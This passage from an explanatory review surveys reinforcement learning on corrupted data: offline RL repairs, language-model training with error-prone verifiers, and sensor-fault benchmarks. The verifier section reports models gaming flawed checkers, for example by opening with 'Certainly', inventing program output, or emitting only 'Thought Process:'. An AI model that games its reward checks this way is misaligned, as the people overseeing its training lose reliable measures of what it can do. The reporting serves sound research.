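The Decision Transformer predicts actions from a sequence of past states, actions and rewards. It stores each state once, so its test is essentially the same in all three columns. The gap between 51.1 and 42.1 roughly shows how much two research groups' results can differ for reasons other than the test.

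Even allowing for that, the order of the other three algorithms reverses, with Robust IQL going from first to last and CQL from last to first. But CQL failed almost completely on small datasets. Across 12 tasks, including some with robot hands and a simulated kitchen, Robust IQL averaged 24.7 and ordinary IQL 24.9, so the repairs brought no benefit.

IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper when next states were altered independently, but 47.6 when the same false states also began the following records. The reason may be that, in the second case, the log contains a record that starts in the false state and shows what really happened next. The network can then learn a sensible value for that state, which makes the previous record's Q target roughly right. If so, the heavy tails that Robust IQL treats result partly from altering the next states independently.

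The adversarial attack was again relatively mild. IQL averaged 32.2 under adversarial state corruption, compared with 24.9 under random state corruption. A false state with a low Q-value for one trained agent isn't necessarily the most harmful to another agent's training.

### Restoring the data before training

ADG repairs a log, which any offline algorithm can then use. It uses diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise from data. These models normally train on clean examples with known amounts of noise added. If some of the examples are already corrupt, the models tend to learn the corruption too.

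Liu and colleagues avoid this by first adding a lot of noise to everything. If the process shrinks a record by a factor √ā and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − ā, a clean record ends up with noise of variance 1 − ā. A record that already contained an error of variance ι² ends up with

$$1-\bar a + \iota^2\bar a$$

For an error of 0.58 standard deviations, the two variances are nearly equal at ā = 0.1 (0.90 and 0.93) but clearly different at ā = 0.9 (0.10 and 0.40). The detector therefore trains only above a certain noise level, where corrupt and clean records look much alike. It then examines the original log at the lowest of those levels, where they are easiest to tell apart.

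For each state, the detector takes a window of 11 steps as input and estimates how much noise the middle step contains. A second diffusion model trains on the records that pass this check, then replaces the ones that fail. Detection and repair were both much worse with a single step as input, and they improved as the window grew to seven steps.

Repairing randomly corrupted states raised the average score over the 12 tasks from 24.9 to 37.4 for IQL, from 24.7 to 40.2 for Robust IQL, and from 45.0 to 58.3 for the Decision Transformer. On one dataset, the whole repair took 0.78 hours, compared with 3.9 hours to train IQL.

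Agents did better with the repaired data than with the suspicious records deleted, even when Liu and colleagues also removed every false record that the detector had missed. This is probably because deletion leaves a smaller dataset with gaps in its trajectories. The repair method also partly recovered missing data. With 30% of the actions set to zero, it raised the score on Hopper from 14.0 to 45.5, compared with 81.8 with complete data.

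The false states in the tests were chosen independently of one another, so most windows contained several correct neighbours. A sensor that stays broken for a minute would leave windows with no correct neighbours.

### Weighting whole trajectories

Pandian and Baheri keep the corrupt data but give them less influence. Their method needs a small set of trajectories that someone has verified. A classifier learns to tell these from the main dataset and gives each trajectory τ a score d(τ) between 0 and 1. The weight in the imitation step is

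$$w(\tau) = \frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)}$$

limited to the range from 0.001 to 2. A trajectory that the classifier can't tell from either set has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 1. One with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.11.

The weighted method stayed stable when next states were shuffled in the later part of each affected trajectory. The performance of BCQ, an offline form of Q-learning that restricts the agent to actions resembling the recorded ones, dropped by 60% at high corruption rates. The performance of plain imitation dropped by 40–50% when every trajectory was corrupted.

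That last result is puzzling, because plain imitation never uses the next state. Perhaps the software stores each state only once, so shuffling the next states also shuffles the states from which the agent learns its actions. The test would then measure linked errors.

The weighted method's results at a corruption rate of 100% are just as hard to explain. On HalfCheetah with false actions, it kept a return above 10,000 while plain imitation fell to about 2,500. But when every trajectory is corrupt, weighting should help little, because there are no clean ones to favour. The guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because the method is unbiased only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the corruption rate. A limit of 2 satisfies that only for corruption rates up to 50%.

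### Changing how the networks train

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, leave the data and the loss functions alone and change only the optimiser. They suspect that corrupt data lead a network to settings where a tiny change in its weights θ makes the loss L much larger. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

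$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

The method computes the gradient at θ′ and uses it to update the original weights θ. This steers training towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It worked best when applied only to the network for V.

With 30% corruption, it raised IQL's average from 34.5 to 44.4 under random attacks and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial ones. About four-fifths of the adversarial gain came from Hopper. Xu and Chen call the improvement consistent, which is true of IQL, but Robust IQL did worse in four of its 12 settings. The tests used three seeds and covered false states and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, but not false next states, where IQL is weakest.

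In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) change the policy instead. Their network proposes several actions for each state. One part of the training pulls the proposals towards the recorded action and pushes them apart from one another, while another part moves them towards higher Q-values. They report that the agent stays close to its clean-data performance when data quality drops, while competing methods struggle. The policy follows the gradient of the Q-values, as in the version of IQL that collapsed, but the pull towards recorded actions may prevent a collapse here.

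### Returning to the environment

An operator may train an agent on a log and then let it keep learning as it acts in the environment. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 30% corruption in the log and 50% in the new data. The environment behaves normally, and the errors arise when the software stores new transitions.

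More experience didn't always help. When Robust IQL simply continued training, its average fell from 58.4 to 54.9. He et al. attribute part of the problem to the policy, which also develops heavy tails and gives some probability to many poor actions. This matters little in offline tests, where the agent always takes its most probable action, but an agent that explores by sampling from its policy will sometimes take a poor one. Robust IQL's policy had heavier tails than ordinary IQL's, so the repair to the Q-values may make this problem worse.

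Their method, RPEX, freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses between the two with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a_i)/T} + c\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)},\,-10{,}000,\,100\right)$$

where T and c are constants. The second term penalises an action that is both worse than usual and improbable under its own policy. With c = 0.1 and Q − V = −0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for an action with a probability of 0.5, and 5 for one with a probability of 0.01. The total can be negative, which a probability can't be, so the code presumably sets a floor.

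The table shows the average score of Robust IQL before and after fine-tuning with RPEX.

| Corrupted element | After offline training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 68.4 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 63.9 |
| States | 43.4 | 42.0 |

When the actions were false, the agents ended up scoring above 100, the score defined as expert performance, but they gained nothing from the new experience when the states were false.

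## Language models trained on a checker that errs

Language models learn mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier checks the model's answers and its score is the reward. Like a robot's reward sensor, the verifier makes mistakes. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, and a short set of unit tests may pass a program that fails on other inputs.

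*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, collects measurements of these errors. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model used as the checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

To test how a checker's errors affect training, researchers corrupt some of the marks or answer keys, then evaluate the trained model with an accurate verifier.

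### From marks to updates

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each a mark r of 1 or 0. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average mark, in standard deviations:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If three of eight answers get a 1, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Those three answers have an advantage of 1.29 and the other five have −0.77, so the update makes the three more probable and the five less probable.

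If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. But when all eight are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one, the rejected answer has an advantage of −2.65, so the update pushes the model away from a correct solution.

### One number for two kinds of error

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one quantity. A right answer's average mark is the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. A wrong answer's average mark is the false-positive rate. The difference is

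$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the determinant of the two-level confusion matrix, 1 − e₊ − e₋. It is 1 for a verifier that makes no errors, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If 40 out of 100 answers are right, it accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. More than a third of the accepted answers are wrong, but right answers still get higher marks on average. With a mark of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Right answers therefore have an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, and wrong ones have (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4. The gap is 1.0, compared with 2.04 for an accurate verifier.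 In a large group, the gap is always J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks.

### The threshold at zero

Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. In the simplest version of the analysis by Rad and colleagues, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the step size. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over. At J = 0 the model drifts without direction. The factor p²(1 − p)² means that a question the model never solves teaches it nothing, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

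According to this formula, any verifier with a positive J eventually leads to the same perfect score, and noise only slows training. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps. That is about right at first, but the delay grows as training continues. For the verifier above, integrating the formula from p = 0.6 shows that reaching 10% wrong answers takes 2.3 times as many updates as with an accurate verifier, and reaching 1% takes 4.5 times as many. Near the end, almost every rejected answer is a false negative. These errors keep σ large, so the few wrong answers stand out less.

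They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers. Each score below is the percentage of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
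| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the final score is still open, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were behind. The experiment also left out the penalty that many training set-ups apply when a model moves away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the theory predicts that the final score depends on J.

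The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the formula predicts. Such a weak signal should damage the model less than a tenth as fast as an accurate verifier improves it. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the training software scores as zero when they exceed the length limit. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but under that formula the verifier without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. Early training explains the result better. When a model rarely succeeds and the verifier accepts no wrong answers, an accepted answer is rare and gets a large advantage. When the verifier also accepts 70% of wrong answers, accepted answers are common and a right one gets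 only a small advantage. If every problem were equally hard, the average push in a group of eight would initially be about a quarter stronger with the false negatives than with the false positives. The same calculation gives the reverse order for problems that the model solves more than half the time, so the result may not hold for a stronger model.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. The gain was surprising because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths contest.

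Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change the probability of each piece of text. They argued that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

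Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

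Memorised test problems may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used coin-toss rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on prompts made of random tokens. Some runs put an instruction to solve a maths problem around the tokens, and others used the tokens alone. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two kinds of run, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The rewards carried no information, so the difference must have come from the prompt. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates happen to strengthen it.

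A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from a noisy verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend using a run with random rewards as a baseline and testing on problems newer than the model.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model on reference answers that were meant to be wrong, again with large gains. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those answers and found that at least 16.4% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the key's answer when it was written in a different format. This weakens the result for wrong answers, but it cannot explain the coin-toss gains, because those runs did not use reference answers.

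### Small losses and large ones

Zhu and Kang removed the right answers from that dataset and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that were left. When every reference answer was wrong, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on clean data. They also tested five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, on data where half the reference answers were wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, about the same as plain GRPO.

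A month later, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reported much more tolerance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Every time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for its 16 answers with probability p. Inverting a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

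At p = 0.2, the average update is 60% as large as with clean marks and still in the right direction. The table shows how many points below clean training the models scored in each of the two studies.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Task | Short Python programs | Competition maths |
| Error | Inverted marks, drawn afresh each time | A wrong reference answer, the same each time |
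| 10% noise | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 20% noise | 0.6 | – |
| 30% noise | 2.0 | – |
| 40% noise | 8.4 | – |
| 50% noise | 53.5 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| 100% noise | – | 9.8 |

The studies' results barely conflict at low noise. In the coding test, the 95% confidence interval for the loss at 20% noise runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 2.9, which includes the 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang measured at 10%.

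At 50% noise, the study that found tolerance has by far the larger loss, because the two studies' noise percentages measure different things. Inverting half the marks makes the true-positive and false-positive rates equal, so J is 0. If half the reference answers are wrong, the verifier rejects half the right answers, but it accepts a wrong answer only if that answer matches the incorrect reference answer. If one in five wrong answers to the affected questions matches, the overall false-positive rate is 10% and J is 0.4.

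Part of the tolerance to noise in the coding test may also have come from a formatting penalty that the noise did not affect. Answers without a properly formatted block of code always got −0.25. The untrained model scored 0.487 and often reached its length limit before finishing, and training without noise raised its score to 0.890. Plesner and colleagues could not separate how much of that gain came from better programming and how much from learning to finish and format an answer.

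The way they grouped the errors also helped. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when they inverted whole groups, against 0.884 for clean training. It was 0.863 when they flipped the marks of individual answers at the same rate, and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results. The scores for individual flips come from only two runs each, but the direction makes sense. If all 16 answers in a group are right, inverting the whole group leaves the marks equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Flipping answers individually puts at least one false mark in such a group 81% of the time, and each false mark produces a large false advantage.

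### Errors that cancel and errors that agree with the model

Plesner and colleagues ran 260 training steps of 48 problems, so each problem came up about 33 times. When the noise is drawn afresh each time, a problem almost never gets more inverted groups than correct ones at 20% noise. At 30% this happens to fewer than 1% of problems, and at 40% to about one in eight. This pattern fits the scores, which hold up until 30% and then drop. The errors cancel much as zero-mean reward noise does.

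A wrong reference answer stays the same every time the model revisits the question. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the reference. The true-positive rate is zero, so J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is zero or negative for that question, and more visits only strengthen the wrong answer. J is 1 for a question with a correct reference answer, but an average J of 0.4 over the dataset doesn't show this difference.

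Repetition alone does not cause most of the damage, though. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with two kinds of wrong answer key. One was text that the model was unlikely ever to produce, and the other was a wrong answer that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths tests, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8.

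| Share of wrong keys | Answers the model never gives | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

If the model never matches an answer key, all its answers to that question score zero, so the model learns nothing from that question but isn't misled. Even with 90% of the keys useless in this way, the model learned a good deal from the remaining 80 problems. With 90% of the keys replaced by its own wrong answers, it ended up worse than before training. At lower noise levels, the two kinds of bad key led to surprisingly similar maths scores, but at 50% noise the model trained on its own mistakes did much worse on three general tests, averaging 49.1 against 57.2.

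Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that came from the model they were training, which made those keys easy to match. The model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the right ones. It also wrote shorter answers than the untrained model and solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". In a separate test with random whole numbers as keys, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score, probably because the verifier could reward only lucky guesses.

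The test of natural errors is the most relevant to practice. Of 600 examples taken from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 had errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

So the disagreement comes mostly from the kind of error, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. Independent flips slow learning down, while wrong keys that match the model's habits reinforce them. But neither study tested the other's kind of error on its own model, and models differ in how much error they tolerate. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9 on clean data. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay.

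### Errors that a model learns to trigger

The error rates stay fixed in all the tests with random flips. But a real verifier may have a weakness that the model rarely encounters at first and later exploits on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such weaknesses into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and caught up. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

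False positives were more dangerous. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Every answer now got full marks, so training no longer favoured correct ones, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write a short program and invent the program's output, and only 0.6% of its answers were right. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little compared with ordinary answers.

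A verifier like this can have a J close to 1 before training because few answers contain the trigger, but J falls as the model learns to use the trigger. In a test with a verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. The initial error rate doesn't predict the damage either. Some verifiers that accepted errors on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse. Accepting errors on both sides makes the verifier wrong more often, but it only made progress level off.

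As with the house robot in the shower, the agent's own choices determine how much of its reward is false. This also happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that tended to accept answers with a typical opening phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect ones. Each result comes from a single run.

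### Correcting the marks

If the error rates are known, the surrogate-reward formula produces rewards that are correct on average. However, applying it directly to the checker's rewards has no effect in GRPO. When J is positive, the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Researchers therefore apply the correction after GRPO has computed the advantages.

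Gupta and Joshi describe two versions of the correction. The backward correction needs both error rates and becomes erratic as J approaches zero. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a programmer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. In a test where the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

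The forward correction was one of the five algorithms that failed when reference answers were wrong, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong ones. A single rate for the whole dataset can't help when some questions have a J of 1 and others have a negative J, because scaling the updates changes how fast the model moves on each question but not the direction.

Wrong keys have to be found and replaced. Yang and colleagues do this during training, using the answer that the model gives most often to each question. Their method replaces the key with this majority answer if two conditions hold:

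1. The majority answer's share of the group has tended to rise over the course of training.
2. The current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority most often so far.

With half the keys wrong, the method raised the average maths score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the model never matched the wrong keys, and from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong keys came from its own mistakes. More than 90% of the majority answers it selected were right. The method works because training on good keys also improves the model's answers to questions with bad ones. With 90% of the keys drawn from the model's mistakes, too few good keys remained, and the model scored 25.1, barely above 24.8 without training. A mistake the model makes more and more consistently would pass both checks and end up in the key.

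Other repairs improve the verifier. TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. The TinyV paper does not report how many wrong answers the model accepts, an important omission because rechecking rejected answers can add false positives but can't remove any. For errors that a model can trigger, Egashira and colleagues tried switching to an accurate verifier at intervals. When they used it on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

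In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless phrases it had wrongly accepted. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that these phrases had caused in earlier runs. A new search then found other phrases that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. Gupta and Joshi advise researchers to measure both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a verifier's accuracy can change as the answers do. One verifier without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

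## Faulty sensors after training: the RobustRLlib tests

A sensor can also fail once a trained agent is in use. To test this, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trained agents, froze their policies and ran them under 273 perturbation configurations. Each configuration is a fault, or a combination of faults, of a given size in a given task.

The library holds 23 algorithms: six standard ones such as PPO and IQL, 15 built for robustness, and two that also try to respect safety limits. Three of the robust ones matter most here:

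- **DR-SAC** trains in a simulator that changes physical properties such as gravity from episode to episode.
- **ATLA-SA** trains PPO against a second agent that distorts its observations. Its network has a memory of 100 steps.
- **RORL**, an offline method, trains its networks to give similar outputs for similar states.

The main comparison covers 220 configurations, each changing one property of a task. According to the paper's list, 212 of them change the physics, such as friction or motor strength, and eight alter the agent's actions. None of the 220 alters a sensor reading. Sensor faults appear in a second group of 44 configurations, made up of 22 faults on the simulated robot Hopper, each tested on both online and offline agents. The last nine configurations belong to the tests of combined faults.

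### How the tests specify a false reading

Five of the 22 faults on Hopper change the values that the policy observes.

| Fault | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Relative Gaussian noise | Each quantity, plus noise of 10% of that quantity's standard deviation |
| Fixed Gaussian noise | Each quantity, plus noise with σ = 0.1 |
| Uniform noise | Each quantity, plus a number between −0.1 and 0.1 |
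| Adversarial, 0.02 | A false state, within 0.02 of the true one, chosen to change the policy's action |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | The same, within 0.05 |

An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is almost six degrees, but an error of 0.1 radians per second is minor for a joint that turns at several radians per second. Relative noise avoids this problem. Three more faults delay the observations by 2 to 16 milliseconds on a robot that chooses an action every 8 milliseconds.

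The software draws new random noise at every step. It can also draw an offset at the start of an episode and keep it fixed, which imitates a badly calibrated sensor, but none of the five settings uses this option.

Hopper scores use the same scale as in the tests on recorded datasets, where a random policy's return (about −20) scores 0 and an expert's (about 3,234) scores 100.

Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran every policy for 20 episodes per configuration, using the same evaluation seed throughout. Each algorithm's average score in a configuration therefore comes from 100 episodes but only five trained policies. If the five policies' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average would be about ±12, and running more episodes would barely narrow it.

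### Where the ten-point lead comes from

Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest of four levels of change and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. For the walking robots, the mildest level raises or lowers gravity by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

These figures come from the 220 configurations without sensor faults, so they measure robustness to changed physics. DR-SAC's training also included changes of up to 10% on those robots, so the mildest tests there were at the edge of its training range. This probably explains some of the larger lead at that level.

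A robust method may beat the average standard algorithm simply because it builds on a good one. The table therefore compares each group with all six standard algorithms and then, where possible, with the algorithms its own members build on.

| Group of robust methods | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over their own base algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
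| Online, varied environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered or added data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

For the last two groups, the confidence interval for the lead over the base algorithm includes zero. Most of their apparent advantage comes from IQL.

An earlier comparison, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), reported that ordinary methods generally did about as well as methods designed for robustness. Policies in its tests withstood disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. The offline results above are close to that finding, but the online methods had leads of 5.5 and 6.6 points.

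### Which methods coped with which faults

ATLA-SA had the best online results on Hopper under false observations, the fault it was designed for, and under disturbed actions. DR-SAC led under changed physics, its intended target, and under delayed actions. The best offline method varied by fault. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it does best. The online results fit a weaker version of this claim, since each of the two methods led in the category it was designed for and in one other.

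ATLA-SA's success with false observations may not be due only to its training against them. It also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, because Chen and colleagues kept the settings from the original ATLA work. Its memory could also help it smooth out noise. The adversarial results are harder to interpret because the attack is designed for networks without memory.

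Combined faults cut the scores of ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods, to less than half of normal. On Hopper, the combination included altered friction and mass, pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions, but no false observations. Delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, since a robot that reacts late while balancing falls over. On the other task, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, the combination did include sensor noise. But it also multiplied the mass of the arm's parts by as much as 32 and the damping of its joints by as much as 1,800, so the low scores there are weak evidence about the effect of moderate sensor noise.

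A separate test on a camera-guided robot shows that a larger image error can do less harm than a smaller one. The robot ran π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, fine-tuned to put a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images by 13% and cut performance to a third of normal, while a change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

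### Acting on a false reading and learning from one

A false observation can change a frozen policy's next action, and therefore the robot's real position. Reward noise can affect a frozen policy's actions only if the policy takes past rewards as an input, as the Decision Transformer does.

Chen and colleagues applied reward faults during training, then scored the trained policies on the normal task. They used Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, uniform noise with the same standard deviation, and a constant error of matching size. In further runs, they held back rewards for 4 to 64 steps.

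When observations are faulty, acting well after training and learning from the faulty data are separate abilities. The delivery robot's best action is "forward" in the depot, the corridor and the lobby. Once it has learned this, it will deliver the parcel even if its sensor reports the depot at every step. But during training, a single false report of the depot distorted its Q-values. A perfect score with a broken sensor would therefore not be evidence that the robot could have learned from that sensor's log. An agent may also learn well by averaging thousands of noisy readings, then fail because it has to act on one reading at a time.

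Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a set of more than 60 tasks in which testers can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, during or after training. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 or 0.15 to a PPO agent's observations on HalfCheetah. Its performance dropped faster when the noise appeared only in testing than when the agent had also trained with it. Training with a fault can evidently prepare a policy for it, but when noise is present in both training and testing, the score doesn't distinguish what the agent learned from how well it copes with the noise.

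Gu and colleagues also label one experiment a post-training attack on rewards, but the agents trained with noisy rewards and were tested without noise. The results suggested that such training may even improve performance in a clean environment.

In another test, a language model acted as the attacker. It received the robot's state and reward and returned a slightly altered state. These altered states harmed PPO more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. The uniform noise was biased, because that range contains only positive errors.

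### A maze with blind spots

Noise that changes at every step poorly imitates a sensor that stops working in one place. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) sent a simulated ground robot through a 10-by-10-metre maze with a faulty zone at a random position. Inside the zone, the camera image went black or the lidar, which measures distances with a laser, received strong Gaussian noise.

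The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal. TD3 is related to Q-learning but handles continuous actions, and DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. The agents that trained with faults did so in zones of 3 by 3 metres.

| Agent and sensor | Zone in the faulty test | Normal training, clean test | Normal training, faulty test | Practice with faults, clean test | Practice with faults, faulty test |
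|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, lidar | 7 × 7 m | 83.0 | 35.2 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| TD3, camera | 3 × 3 m | 88.8 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| DreamerV3, camera | 3 × 3 m | 90.8 | 73.2 | 86.4 | 80.6 |

Training with faults improved these results in the faulty maze and worsened them in the clean one, but TD3 with lidar did worse on every map after training with noise. Wisniewski and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times but apparently trained each agent only once, so small differences could be due to chance in training.

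The higher success rate came with more crashes. In 100 runs with the largest lidar zone, the normally trained PPO agent reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50. The agent trained with faults had learned to keep driving when its sensor was unreliable, and it reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times.

The reward function encouraged this. Reaching the goal earned 1, a crash cost 1, and every other step cost 1/50, with a limit of 50 steps. A robot that stood still until time ran out therefore lost 1 in total, as much as a crash cost. Apart from the small penalties on the way, driving blind was worth the risk at any chance of success. If a crash had cost 5, driving blind would have paid only when the chance p of reaching the goal satisfied

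$$p - 5(1-p) > -1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict when a robot arm had to open a drawer under changed physics. Two methods each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but one kept joint strain within its limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

### Faults that last

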